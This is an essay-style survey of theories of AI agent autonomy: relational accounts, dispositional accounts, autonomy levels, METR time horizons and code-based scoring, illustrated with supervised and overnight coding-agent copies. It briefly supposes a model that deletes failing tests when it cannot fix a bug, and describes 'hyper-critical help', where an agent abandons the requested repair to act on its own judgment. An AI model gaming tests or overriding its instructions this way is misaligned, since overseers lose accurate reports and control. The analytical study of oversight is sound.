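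The board is more open to the idea of autonomy in a machine than its advice about levels suggests. It defines autonomy as a capability that lets an action of a system be automatic or, within programmed limits, self-governing. It rejects numbered levels but accepts degrees of autonomy, describing a continuum from complete human control to high-level supervision. It also wants the armed forces to buy autonomy software separately from vehicles so that they can upgrade one without replacing the other. If the software keeps its abilities when engineers install it in a different aircraft, then at least part of what makes the aircraft autonomous is in the software.

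### The thermostat, the SEAL and the spacecraft

Bradshaw and colleagues wrote their essay on the myths of autonomous systems in response to the board's report. They add seven objections to levels of autonomy, of varying strength. Levels treat different kinds of work as interchangeable and encourage people to think of simultaneous activities as a sequence. Levels also describe how to split duties but not how team members can help each other do better. A machine can be low in self-sufficiency and high in self-directedness, so it has no clear place on a single scale, although this could be a reason to use two scales. The objection that levels give designers too little guidance is about how useful levels are and doesn't settle what autonomy is.

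The objection most relevant to that question is that autonomy is relative to the context of activity. Bradshaw and colleagues call autonomy "an idealized characterization" of how the machine, the work and the situation interact. They therefore consider it a mistake to treat autonomy as a component that engineers can add to a system.

The household thermostat is an extreme example. It is about as simple as a machine can be, yet it scores well on both self-sufficiency and self-directedness, at least until it drifts out of calibration. It does so because its task is so narrow. Almost any machine will seem autonomous if people constrain its task and setting enough.

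US Navy SEALs are elite commandos whose work demands knowledge and reasoning, and people usually think of them as highly autonomous in that work. But each SEAL depends on teammates for things no individual could do, and the team depends on the wider Navy mission and on other units nearby. If a SEAL counts as autonomous despite this dependence, autonomy cannot mean doing without others.

Bradshaw and colleagues use NASA's close management of its Mars rovers to show that responsibility also affects how freely a machine works. People decide how much authority to give a machine, and only people have to answer for the outcome. Distance can be a reason to give a machine more freedom. NASA designed its Remote Agent Architecture to run distant spacecraft without human intervention because signals took too long to travel to Earth and back for anyone to deal with an urgent problem. If the same software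 had run a spacecraft orbiting Earth, a controller could have watched it all the time.

Bradshaw and colleagues agree with Parasuraman and colleagues that automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing it. A robot that does a household chore on its own still leaves its owner to set goals and check progress. They cite what David Woods and Erik Hollnagel call the law of stretched systems, by which people use any improvement to work faster or attempt more. The growth from 20 patrols to 85 fits this law well. Such cases show that giving a machine more to do need not reduce the number of people around it. The machine's own abilities still matter, because the demand for 85 patrols depended on having aircraft that could fly them.

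### Autonomous from whom, and for what

The most exact version of the relational view comes from the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi. In slides for a talk, Castelfranchi (2011) describes an agent *X* as autonomous from *Y*, in context *C*, with respect to goal *g*. The same agent may not be autonomous from somebody else, in another context or for another goal, so saying only that *X* is autonomous leaves *Y*, *C* and *g* unspecified.

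During the night, the copy is autonomous from its programmer in choosing commands but not in choosing what to work on. People who disagree about whether it is "really" autonomous can specify from whom, in which decisions and when, and often find that they were discussing different relations.

Castelfranchi also reached Suchman's point about instructions, but by asking what happens when one agent hands a task to another. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) represents a task as a pair τ = (α, *g*), where α is an action and *g* is the state of the world it should produce. Delegates(*A*, *B*, τ) means that *A* passes the task to *B*. In closed delegation, *A* specifies the task completely and *B* only carries it out. In open delegation, *A* might specify only *g* and leave *B* to find a suitable α.

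Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that delegation to an autonomous agent is always open to some extent, because the delegator lacks the local and up-to-date knowledge to specify everything and the agent has to monitor and adjust its own actions as it works. This is close to Suchman's account of plans, but Falcone and Castelfranchi expected software agents to exercise the discretion that open delegation requires. One can therefore accept that instructions are always incomplete without concluding that only humans can complete them.

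A drawback of giving an intelligent agent discretion is that it is less likely to do exactly what its client expected. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish several kinds of help. For example, a coding agent asked to repair one faulty function gives literal help if it repairs that function as instructed, overhelp if it also repairs a similar fault elsewhere, and critical help if it gets the requested result by a different method. It gives hyper-critical help if it leaves the requested repair unfinished and serves some interest that the programmer had not considered, perhaps by shutting down the function because it exposes customers' passwords. The agent is less bound by the programmer's wording at each step in this series, even if its permissions stay the same.

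Castelfranchi regards autonomy as a relation, but one that depends partly on the agent's internal workings. In 1995 he argued that certain features of an agent's architecture guarantee its autonomy from others. For example, promises and threats cannot change its beliefs, and it adopts other agents' goals only when doing so serves its own. Castelfranchi and Falcone trace autonomy both to internal resources, such as skills and knowledge, and to external ones, such as access and social norms. Group membership restricts an agent, but it can also supply resources that make the agent more autonomous.

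### Three strengths of the relational claim

These writers make claims of different strengths. The weak claim is that autonomy can be observed only in an arrangement, because nobody can observe how much direction a machine needs until it has a task and somebody who could direct it. Those who think autonomy is intrinsic can easily accept this, since a property can exist before anything reveals it, as a glass is fragile before anything strikes it.

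The moderate claim is that nobody can state a degree of autonomy without naming the task and the people involved. Castelfranchi holds this view explicitly, and it captures most of what the Defense Science Board and Bradshaw and colleagues say. Similarly, a speed has to be stated relative to something, since a passenger sitting still on a moving train is at rest relative to the seat but moving fast relative to the track.

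The moderate claim allows for an exception. If one machine needed less direction than another on every task and under every supervisor, people could call it more autonomous without specifying a task or supervisor.

The strong claim is that there is no autonomy apart from relations. HIIG's *Infrastructures of Autonomy* (2022), a conference programme from a research institute in Berlin, comes close to this by saying that autonomy has meaning only in relation to things such as rules, practices and machines. Suchman and Weber's chapter also tends towards this view. The physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, on whom Suchman draws, holds the most radical version. For Barad, relations come before the things they relate, and a person and a machine become separate only through particular ways of dividing up a situation.

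The title of Suchman and Thimm's interview does not establish the strong claim that autonomy belongs to the arrangement. It is true that no machine acts outside of relations with humans, since people design, build and switch on every machine. But a property can belong to a thing that is never found alone. Every planet is in some gravitational field, for example, and its mass is still intrinsic to it.

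The strong claim also seems hard to reconcile with what happens when somebody replaces one model with another. Suppose a programmer keeps the task, tools and permissions the same, and the new model finishes work for which the old one needed constant help. The difference must come from the models. A defender of the strong claim could answer that people choose where a model ends and its arrangement begins. That is a good answer for permission settings, but it is less convincing for the weights a model learned in training, because engineers can copy them unchanged into a new arrangement.

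### Whether the claim is trivial because it also holds of people

Critics can object that all of this is equally true of humans. Bradshaw and colleagues say that no one is competent at every task in every situation, and the board says that there are no fully autonomous soldiers. Suchman describes Dawn Goodwin's study of patients under anaesthesia, in which the ability to stay alive passes step by step from the patient to staff, machines and routines, and then back. An essay from HIIG concludes that machines are not autonomous in the human sense, but that it is questionable whether humans are either. In an interview recounted in Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis dismisses autonomy free of all outside influence as "a philosophical fantasy". If everyone's autonomy depends on an arrangement, then pointing this out about a drone seems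 to reveal nothing about drones.

The objection is largely right about the weak claim. A drone needs a mission to show what it can do, just as a pianist needs a piano, so the claim does not distinguish people from machines or one machine from another. The claim is still useful advice about testing, though people do not always follow it. The Defense Science Board found that troops often first learned to use autonomous systems in combat, where extra staff had to work around limitations that the developers had not foreseen.

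The objection fails against the moderate claim. All speeds are relative, but some trains are still faster than others. Likewise, once people name the task and the supervisor, they can find large differences in autonomy, including between the supervised copy and the overnight copy. The claim does not separate humans from machines, and it was never meant to. A SEAL and a thermostat both depend on their surroundings, so it is more useful to know what each depends on and for which tasks.

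The strong claim is more vulnerable, because it removes the most obvious way to tell people and machines apart. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, Suchman (2006) responds by asking how people and machines come to count as similar or different in practice, and with what consequences, instead of whether a humanlike machine really has some human property. One consequence is who has to answer for a death. In *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*, Suchman argues that human deliberation must return to decisions about life and death precisely because human abilities are increasingly inseparable from technology. An anaesthetised patient and a ventilator may form a single system for an hour, but if the ventilator fails, an inquiry will question the hospital and the manufacturer.

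This is a reasonable reply, but it relies on a difference between people and machines that does not come from the strong claim. People bear responsibility and machines do not because of law, custom and perhaps what people are like, and someone who held only the moderate claim could say the same. Naming the people in an arrangement already raises the question of which of them must answer for it. The moderate claim also allows for a machine's own contribution, so it can explain why two models given the same job, tools and supervisor may need very different amounts of help.

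## The case that autonomy is a property of the machine

Two models can need very different amounts of help with the same job. People who see autonomy as a property of the machine use the word for whatever in the models explains that difference, but they disagree about what that is. Some say it is the ability to work without help, which a machine has whether or not anyone lets it work that way. Others say it is the ability to set goals or to control its own activity.

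### The glass in its packing

A wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it would survive being dropped. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, a property that concerns what a thing would do under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes packing material as a "masker" because it prevents the breaking without changing the glass. The supervised copy of the coding agent seems to be similar. The approval prompt keeps it from working through the night, but the same model does work through the night elsewhere.

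David Lewis, whose test of exact duplicates separates intrinsic from extrinsic properties, also proposed an analysis of dispositions. Slightly simplified, an object *x* is disposed to do *M* in conditions *C* if it has an intrinsic property *B* such that, if *C* came about and *x* kept *B* for long enough, *C* and *B* would together cause *x* to do *M*. For the glass, *B* is its molecular structure. For a language model, *B* would be its weights (the numbers set in training), *C* would be a task, suitable tools and nobody stepping in, and *M* would be finishing the task. The two copies have the same weights, so they have the same disposition.

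The analysis also explains why some machines only look autonomous. Lewis imagined a person who hates styrofoam and tears up any styrofoam dish when he hears it being struck. Such a dish would break if someone struck it, but it is not fragile, because the breaking comes about in the wrong way. Similarly, a booking program might seem to handle every call unaided while hidden staff type the difficult replies. Someone who thinks autonomy is intrinsic can explain that this impression is wrong because the program's own workings do not produce those replies.

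The philosophers Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reject the usual verdict on the packed glass. They hold that it is not disposed to break when struck, only disposed to break when struck *without its packing*. By the same reasoning, the supervised copy is not disposed to finish a task unaided when it receives one, only when it receives one and has no approver. This is the same disagreement as the one about the two copies. An exact duplicate of the glass, standing bare on a shelf, is plainly disposed to break when struck, so on Choi and Gundersen's view that disposition depends on a thing's surroundings.

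### The key and the changed lock

Some powers depend more obviously on surroundings. A key that can open a certain front door loses that power when a locksmith changes the lock, although nothing has happened to the key. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick used such examples in 2003 to argue that some dispositions are extrinsic. Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, replies to six of her examples and sides with Lewis, who thought all dispositions are intrinsic. One of Park's reasons is the intuition that an object would still have its dispositions in a world containing nothing else. A glass alone in the universe does seem fragile. A key alone in the universe has no door to open, but it would still have the power to turn any lock with matching pins. Changing the lock on one door does not affect that more general power.

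Whether a model's ability is more like a glass's fragility or a key's power to open a door depends on how specifically one describes the ability. The ability to publish changes to a particular company's website is like the key's power, because an administrator can end it by changing a password. The ability to repair ordinary faults in computer code, given a terminal and a clear request, is more like fragility, because it goes wherever the model's weights go. People who call one model more autonomous than another usually mean a general ability like this, so the glass is the better comparison. But a manager who wants to know what the agent in the accounts department might do tonight needs to know what its access allows.

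The comparison with the glass is also weaker than it looks, because a glass needs only a blow to break, while a model needs tools, instructions, time and a well-chosen task before it will finish anything. The more a person has to write into *C*, the more the result depends on the machine's surroundings. If *C* can include anything, nearly any machine counts as autonomous, even Bradshaw and colleagues' thermostat.

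One way to deal with this is to compare how many conditions each machine can cope with. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman point out that one thing can be more fragile than another, which a simple "would break if struck" cannot express. They propose looking at the proportion of suitable conditions in which a thing would break. Similarly, a machine would be more autonomous if it acted unaided in a larger share of suitable conditions. The thermostat would score low and a good coding agent much higher, but somebody would have to decide which conditions are suitable.

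Equally capable machines can differ in how much direction they seek. If they couldn't, a critic could fairly say that the power described so far is just capability, which already has a name. Two models might repair faults equally well while one stops to ask about every vague instruction and the other makes a sensible guess and carries on. The second needs less direction without being more skilful. If the difference comes from training, it is in the weights and every copy inherits it. Instructions can strengthen or weaken the tendency to carry on, as auto mode does when it encourages a model not to stop for questions, but the model already has that tendency. It has a better claim than skill to be called autonomy, because it concerns how much direction a machine seeks.

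### Goals of its own

In *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, the computer scientists Michael Luck, Mark d'Inverno and Steve Munroe define autonomy as the ability to generate one's own goals, so they would not call either of the things described above autonomy. They use "independence" for the degree to which an agent manages without others, and regard it as a practical approximation to autonomy. They conclude that the ability to generate goals is all or nothing, but partly by setting aside the possibility that it comes in degrees.

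Luck and colleagues' scheme starts with objects, which have attributes and abilities. An object becomes an agent when it serves somebody's goal. A knife is the diner's agent while it cuts the steak, and a cup becomes an agent when someone keeps tea in it. Being an agent therefore depends on an object's relation to someone with a goal, and objects qualify easily. But if every agent took its goals from another agent, the goals would have no origin. To supply one, the scheme includes autonomous agents, which produce goals from motivations.

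A motivation, unlike a goal, does not specify anything to achieve. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. In the formal version, each motivation has a kind, a numerical strength and a marker for whether that strength is fixed or can vary. A robot's hunger might grow as its battery runs down. Once the hunger is strong enough, the robot searches its known goals for the one that would relieve it most, and goes to the charger.

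On this account, depending on other people does not make an agent less autonomous. An author who cannot finish a paper without a colleague's help still chose to write it. An autonomous agent may even choose to accept someone else's authority. So no supervisor can raise or lower an agent's autonomy from outside, and designers can influence it only through the motivations they build in. Luck and colleagues warn that this sort of autonomy could be very dangerous in the control of tanks or missiles.

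Under this definition, the supervised copy and the overnight copy are either both autonomous or both not. At first sight neither is, because a programmer gave both of them their task. The overnight copy sets itself smaller goals, such as reproducing a fault before repairing it, but these come from the programmer's goal. If the programmer had only asked for something useful by morning, though, the copy would have had to choose a goal, presumably according to preferences it acquired in training. Luck and colleagues allow designers to supply an agent's motivations, so they can't easily exclude these preferences on the grounds that they really belong to the developer. If trained preferences count, both copies are autonomous, even though the supervised one has to wait for permission to run its next command.

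The same idea appears in recent arguments about AI risk. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) use three levels that Bernard Zeigler proposed in 1990. A system at the first level achieves objectives that others set, one at the second adapts to changes in its environment, and one at the third develops its own objectives. These levels describe the system, but Adewumi and colleagues call a system fully autonomous only if it is at the third level and lacks responsible human oversight, so their conclusion also concerns the people around the machine.

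### Control over one's own activity

In a handbook chapter called *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler starts from the idea that a machine governs itself to the extent that it controls its own activity. It need not control everything that affects it. A skilled footballer cannot control the wind, but can allow for it, or even use it, to score from a free kick.

Wheeler builds on three questions from Margaret Boden, who studied both artificial intelligence and artificial life. How far has the entity's own experience shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour? How far did those mechanisms organise themselves, as a flock of birds does when each bird responds only to its neighbours, instead of following an outside design? And how far can the entity reflect on the mechanisms and change them? Each answer is a matter of degree, so an entity has a position in a three-dimensional space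 and is more autonomous the further out it lies along any axis.

A language model would probably score well on the first question, since training shaped nearly everything it does. The second is harder to judge, because nobody wrote the model's internal rules but developers chose the training examples and the objective. On the third, a model can criticise and revise its plan during a job, although it does not normally rewrite its own weights. The supervised and overnight copies get the same score on all three questions.

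Two of Boden's questions are about a machine's past, which makes this account less intrinsic than it looks. Suppose engineers copy a finished model onto a new computer. The duplicate behaves just as the original does, but it has not learned anything itself. If autonomy requires a machine's mechanisms to come from its own experience, the original has more autonomy than a perfect duplicate, so autonomy is extrinsic by Lewis's test. One could repair the account by treating the duplicate as a continuation of the original, or by asking only whether the machine *can* learn in the future. The ability to reflect and revise needs no such repair, because any exact duplicate would have it.

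Wheeler thinks that full autonomy demands still more: an agent must be able to arrive at its own life-plan and adapt it to evidence. For machines already in use, such as driverless cars, Wheeler adopts a milder sense, in which a machine is autonomous when people cede significant control to it within its domain. A car that must consult a person before it acts or categorises what it sees is not autonomous "in any reasonable sense of the term". The overnight copy meets this milder standard and the supervised copy does not, so Wheeler's chapter supports the intrinsic view only for a kind of autonomy well beyond the kind that current regulation of cars and weapons addresses.

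### The scale from A.0 to A.5

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents by four properties, which are meant to be something regulators can apply. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the power to affect an environment, goal complexity is how complicated the agent's aims can be, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. The paper adapts its autonomy scale from SAE's levels of driving automation. The table below paraphrases the scale, separating the part about the system from the part about the "principal", usually the person or group directing the agent.

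| Level | Autonomy | The system | The principal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A.0 | None | Depends entirely on the principal in order to act | Dictates how it acts |
| A.1 | Restricted | Carries out a single automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2 | Partial | Carries out a range of automated tasks | Stays engaged and ready to take control at any time |
| A.3 | Intermediate | Performs most tasks independently | Gives input on critical decisions |
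| A.4 | High | Performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances | Maintains oversight for when those circumstances do not hold |
| A.5 | Full | Is able to perform all tasks | Exercises no oversight or control |

Lassiter and Bent classify this as a scale of the agent's task performance, unlike scales that describe the role of the agent or the user. But every level mentions the principal, so the scale may also describe the agent's relation to the principal.

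A definition of autonomy can mention another party and still describe a property of the machine. "Fragile" means something like "would break if struck", which describes the object even though something else has to strike it. "Able to perform all tasks without oversight or control" can likewise mean that the system would perform all tasks if nobody oversaw or controlled it. A system under constant supervision could then be at A.5. The lower levels can also be read this way if the principal must stay engaged because the system would otherwise fail, but if the reason is an employer's rules, the level describes the arrangement.

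Kasirzadeh and Gabriel seem to shift from the first reading to the second. They write that reaching higher levels of autonomy requires less frequent and weaker outside direction, and that full autonomy entails the loss of the principal's control. Neither claim follows if autonomy is an ability, because a machine that could work without control may still be under control. Their warnings make sense only if the level describes how people actually use the machine. The two coding agents therefore have the same level under the definition but different levels under the reading that the warnings require.

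They recognise the influence of surroundings but put most of it under efficacy. They say the same underlying model may have a very different profile depending on its environment and the tools people attach to it. Moving these differences into a separate property makes autonomy look more self-contained, but the principal remains in the table.

### Measuring the power to work unaided

If the ability to work unaided belongs to the model itself, it should be measurable. The best-known attempt to measure it is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, defines a model's horizon as the length of task at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert needs. METR uses over a hundred software tasks and reports horizons for 50% and 80% reliability.

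The first step is to time people. METR has experienced professionals, with about five years' experience on average according to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, do the tasks. An agent then attempts the same tasks by itself. Agents usually succeed more often on tasks that take people less time, so METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the successes and failures, with the logarithm of human time along the bottom. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

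*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* describes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2 whatever the value of *k*.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4 to 1 to 1 to 4, and a curve through both points crosses 50% at four hours, which is four times one hour and a quarter of sixteen. So *h* is four hours and *k* is 1. The curve predicts success on about 67% of two-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. The agent's 80% horizon is one hour, and that figure would matter more than the four hours to anyone who wanted to leave it alone with important work.

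Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and developers have released stronger models since. The longest horizons doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and by early 2026 they were growing faster. The figures for the best models are rather uncertain because the test includes few very long tasks, and some of the times listed for people to complete them are guesses.

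By METR's definition, a 12-hour horizon means that the agent fails half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. The agent may work much faster than a person, so the figure doesn't show that it can run for 12 hours without supervision. It also fails at some shorter tasks. And because the tasks all involve software, a hospital can't use the figure to judge how long an agent could manage its appointments.

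*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to a different set of tasks and uses language models to estimate how long each task would take a human. Horizons doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's result, but in early 2026 they were almost four times as long as METR's. The estimated human times may account for some of the gap. Even so, reasonable tests seem to give different horizons for the same model, though they may give similar rates of improvement across models.

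The horizon is closer to self-sufficiency than to self-directedness. It would be the same for the supervised copy and the overnight copy, because METR runs its test outside both copies' workplaces. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite this kind of measurement under goal complexity, not autonomy. Manley and Wasserman's proposal requires a count of how often a machine succeeds across many conditions. The horizon comes close to such a count, and it shows how much the result depends on who chooses the conditions.

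### What travels with the weights

A practical argument for the intrinsic view does not depend on any of these definitions. A company can train a model once and copy its weights exactly into thousands of deployments. Surgeons can't be copied, so a hospital that hires one from elsewhere has to rely on references, and the surgeon will have changed a little by the time they arrive. Because the copied weights are identical at the start of every deployment, a developer can study their tendencies once and spread the cost over every later use.

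This matters most when the tendencies are bad. Suppose training has left a model with a tendency to delete failing tests when it cannot fix the underlying bug. Every copy has the same tendency, and thousands of users may encounter it in the same week. Monitoring each deployment separately would be a slow and expensive way to discover a tendency already present in the first copy. AI companies use similar reasoning when they set capability thresholds for models before release.

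A developer learns more this way if the weights' contribution combines predictably with everything else, as mass does with gravity. But no comparable formula predicts an agent's behaviour in a particular office from its time horizon. The result also depends on the tools the tester supplies, and better tools might later make the same weights look much more autonomous.

The machine is identical in every deployment, and it is the part of the arrangement that outsiders are least able to inspect. Even someone who believes autonomy exists only in the relations among people, tools and tasks would therefore have as much reason as anyone to want the machine tested.

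## Autonomy as a setting chosen by designers and users

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy depends on how often it has to consult its user, and that developers can choose this deliberately. Developers could keep the model, its tools and its surroundings the same and still build the agent to involve its user constantly, occasionally or never. On this view, the supervised copy and the overnight copy of the coding agent differ in autonomy because somebody configured them differently. Testing a model therefore does not settle how often it will have to consult someone once a company puts it to work.

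This position shares something with each of its rivals. A setting is a definite fact about an agent that an engineer can look up, but it describes how the agent deals with a person, and it can change while the model's weights stay the same.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define their levels by the role left to the user, the person or AI system that makes the original request. They illustrate the levels with one imaginary agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. At every level, the agent has the same model and computer and gets the same request, to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

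| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request | Control the user keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent helps on demand, for example by summarising a report. | The user manages the plan and starts or approves each of the agent's actions. |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. | The user can change the agent's work or take it over at any point. |
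| L3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work but asks the user which topics to explore and whether its sources are reliable. | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over. |
| L4 | Approver | The agent chooses its own sources and data, and contacts the user when it needs a password or a decision confirmed. | The user approves consequential actions and can specify beforehand which ones need approval. |
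| L5 | Observer | The agent writes the whole report alone and finds its own way around obstacles. | The user can read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off switch. |

L3 and L4 are easy to confuse. An L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while an L4 agent would choose a format itself, such as a casual document with bullet points, and ask the user to confirm it.

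An agent with a low level of autonomy can still be capable. The L1 agent may be able to plan the research, but its developers built it to leave planning to the user. Feng and colleagues think a low level suits high-stakes expert work, where mistakes are serious and somebody has to answer for them. It also suits people who want to learn, such as a language student, who gains little from an agent that translates every sentence.

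Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of L5 outweigh its benefits in most cases, because small errors can build up over many steps with nobody to correct them. They allow for exceptions, such as an agent in a sealed test environment, or one working with material so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse.

### The calculator agent

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they define broadly as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, because it can do almost nothing except arithmetic, but a great deal of autonomy, because it works unsupervised. An agent that has many powerful tools but asks its user for feedback before using them has more agency and less autonomy.

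Developers therefore have two ways to restrain an agent. A programmer worried about what the overnight copy might do to a live website could reduce the copy's agency by letting it run freely without access to the site. The programmer could instead reduce its autonomy by granting access but requiring approval for every change.

The example is less convincing as proof that autonomy is independent of capability. The calculator agent can work unsupervised because it is good at the one thing it does. If its owner asked it to check a company's accounts for fraud, it would need supervision. A machine with few abilities, like the household thermostat, can work well at a high autonomy setting only if somebody gives it a narrow enough task.

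The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy, which they call an assisted evaluation, also depends on capability. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen score, it is at L5. If it falls short, a standby user gives it approvals and rejections, as at L4, then the fuller advice of L3, and so on until it reaches the score. The agent's level corresponds to the least user involvement it needed to reach that score.

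Suppose developers put a strong model and a weak model into the same software with the same settings. If the strong model passes the test alone and the weak one needs advice, the test puts them at different levels even though the developers made the same choices for both. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which is closer to self-sufficiency than to a setting.

### Capability as a ceiling

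On a more cautious version of this position, a system's capability limits how much autonomy people can give it but doesn't determine how much they do give it. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, rate AI systems by performance and generality, and separately describe how people might work with them. Their six levels of autonomy run from no AI at Level 0 through AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert to AI as an agent at Level 5. These names describe the AI's role, whereas those used by Feng and colleagues describe the user's, so their "consultant" is a person whom the AI calls on for help.

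According to Morris and colleagues, greater capability "unlocks" new ways of working but does not determine which one people choose. Even if cars that can drive themselves anywhere become widely available, people may still drive by hand for lessons, licensing exams or pleasure. A narrow system usually has to perform better than a general one to unlock the same level of autonomy, because a general system's abilities are uneven and it may already be strong at the task.

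In 2023 Morris and colleagues listed autonomous personal assistants as not yet unlocked, meaning that this way of working was not yet likely to succeed. People now leave agents to work overnight, but it is less clear that those agents meet the standard for Level 5, which assumes that an AI will act as people intend without continuous oversight and will know when to consult them. People can leave even an unsuitable model unattended, so a machine can have more autonomy than its capability makes wise.

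*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme at ExxonMobil that gives each AI system two grades, one from C1 to C5 for capability and one from A1 to A5 for the autonomy the company allows. The capability grade sets the maximum autonomy grade, and reviewers start from that maximum and lower it until they find the risk acceptable.

One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Reviewers graded it C4, able to pursue a goal through many steps, but the company runs it at A3, where a person supervises and approves consequential actions. A bad repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who must review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is graded C3 but runs at A2, where it only gives advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. The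 company could move the data system from A3 to A2 and back without reassessing what it can do.

These cases show that an organisation can hold a capable system below its limit, but not that it could safely let one exceed that limit, which the company's scheme does not allow. The scheme also fits the calculator agent badly. A system that only returns results when called is at C1, which permits only A1, where a person starts every task. Yet Zheng and colleagues also say that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, and arithmetic is a very tightly constrained scope.

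### Whether more automation means less control

Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, state the usual view that people give up more control as a system becomes more autonomous. Autonomy would then be set on a single scale with human control at one end. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, recommends separate settings for automation and human control, and argues that designers should often increase both.

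An airbag has high automation and low human control, because it must act before a person could decide anything. Playing the piano involves low automation and high human control, because the player wants to master the skill. Surgical robots can be high on both, because they help surgeons make more precise incisions in hard-to-reach organs while keeping the surgeon in charge. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are low on both.

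Shneiderman does not want to maximize either automation or human control. He treats Boeing's 737 MAX as a case of excessive automation. Its manual did not describe an automatic flight-control system called MCAS, and pilots had no training in how to override it. People can also have too much control, which is why a self-cleaning oven locks its door above 600°F.

Shneiderman's view conflicts with Mitchell and colleagues' view less than it seems to. He often writes "automation/autonomy" as if they were the same, but his examples suggest that they differ. A land mine has very little automation, but once laid, it acts without any human direction. If autonomy means acting without human direction, then increasing autonomy reduces human direction by definition. Increasing automation need not, because a machine can do more of the work while a person still directs it.

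The supervised and overnight copies of the coding agent, for example, are equally automated because both write all the code, but the programmer has far more control over the supervised copy. However, reading every command before it runs limits the agent to the programmer's reading speed, so the faster agents become, the more speed they lose to this supervision.

### Scoring autonomy from an agent's code

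If autonomy is a setting, an inspector might be able to find it in an agent's code without running the agent. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, using AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents from language models. They inspected the orchestration code, the software that connects a model to its tools, to people and to other models.

They scored each application as having lower, middle or higher autonomy on five attributes. An application's *impact* depends on the actions it can take and the environment it can reach. Its *oversight* depends on how freely its component agents interact, whether they consult a human, and how well people can observe what they do.

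One line of code sometimes largely determines an autonomy score. AutoGen's human-input parameter has three possible values. "Always" makes an agent seek input after every step, which counts as lower autonomy. "Terminate", the middle value, involves the user in deciding when to stop, and "never" counts as higher autonomy. Another line determines whether the agent's code runs inside a Docker container, which prevents the code from directly altering the host computer.

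Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight received the higher score for actions, generally because they could run arbitrary code. Seven received it for their environment and seven for never consulting a human, although all ten had logs. Cihon and colleagues picked a small sample of popular or otherwise significant projects, so these proportions are weak evidence about agents in general.

The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed more on human involvement (0.65) than on actions (0.30), because developers can add hard-to-trace tools of their own. Most developers kept AutoGen's default settings, though one project, Composio, consistently ran code outside the protective container. The developers of a popular framework may therefore influence the autonomy of many products.

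An agent's code doesn't fully show how autonomous the agent is. An AutoGen agent set to "always" may continue after a delay if its developer has also given it an automatic reply. One agent may talk to the user while others do most of the work unseen. Nor does the code show whether the user is competent to judge what the agent proposes. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several searches, and answer that it may depend on the actions.

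Some products let users choose how autonomously they operate. A programming tool with manual and automatic modes has the same source code whether someone supervises it or leaves it running overnight, so an inspector would also need each session's settings to determine how autonomous it was.

Cihon and colleagues also count both an agent's actions and its lack of human involvement as aspects of autonomy, whereas Feng and colleagues would assign the calculator agent's limited actions to agency. Under Cihon and colleagues' scheme, that agent would get the middle score for its actions, because it has a ready-made tool for one specific purpose, and the higher score for its lack of human involvement. Both teams regard autonomy as something developers build, but they disagree about which of the developers' choices count towards it.

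### One case on three scales

Suppose a third, watched copy of the coding agent runs commands without waiting for approval while a programmer watches, and the programmer can stop it, send a correction and let it continue. The table below grades the three copies on Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, Feng and colleagues' five levels, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale from A.0 to A.5. The last scale has two columns because its wording can describe either how closely somebody oversees a system or what the system can do. The grades are judgements, as none of the scales was written for exactly these cases.

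| Copy | Ten levels | User's role | A scale, as oversight | A scale, as ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | 5 | L1 | A.2 | A.4 |
| Watched | 6 or 7 | L3 | A.2 | A.4 |
| Overnight | 7 | L4 or L5 | A.4 | A.4 |

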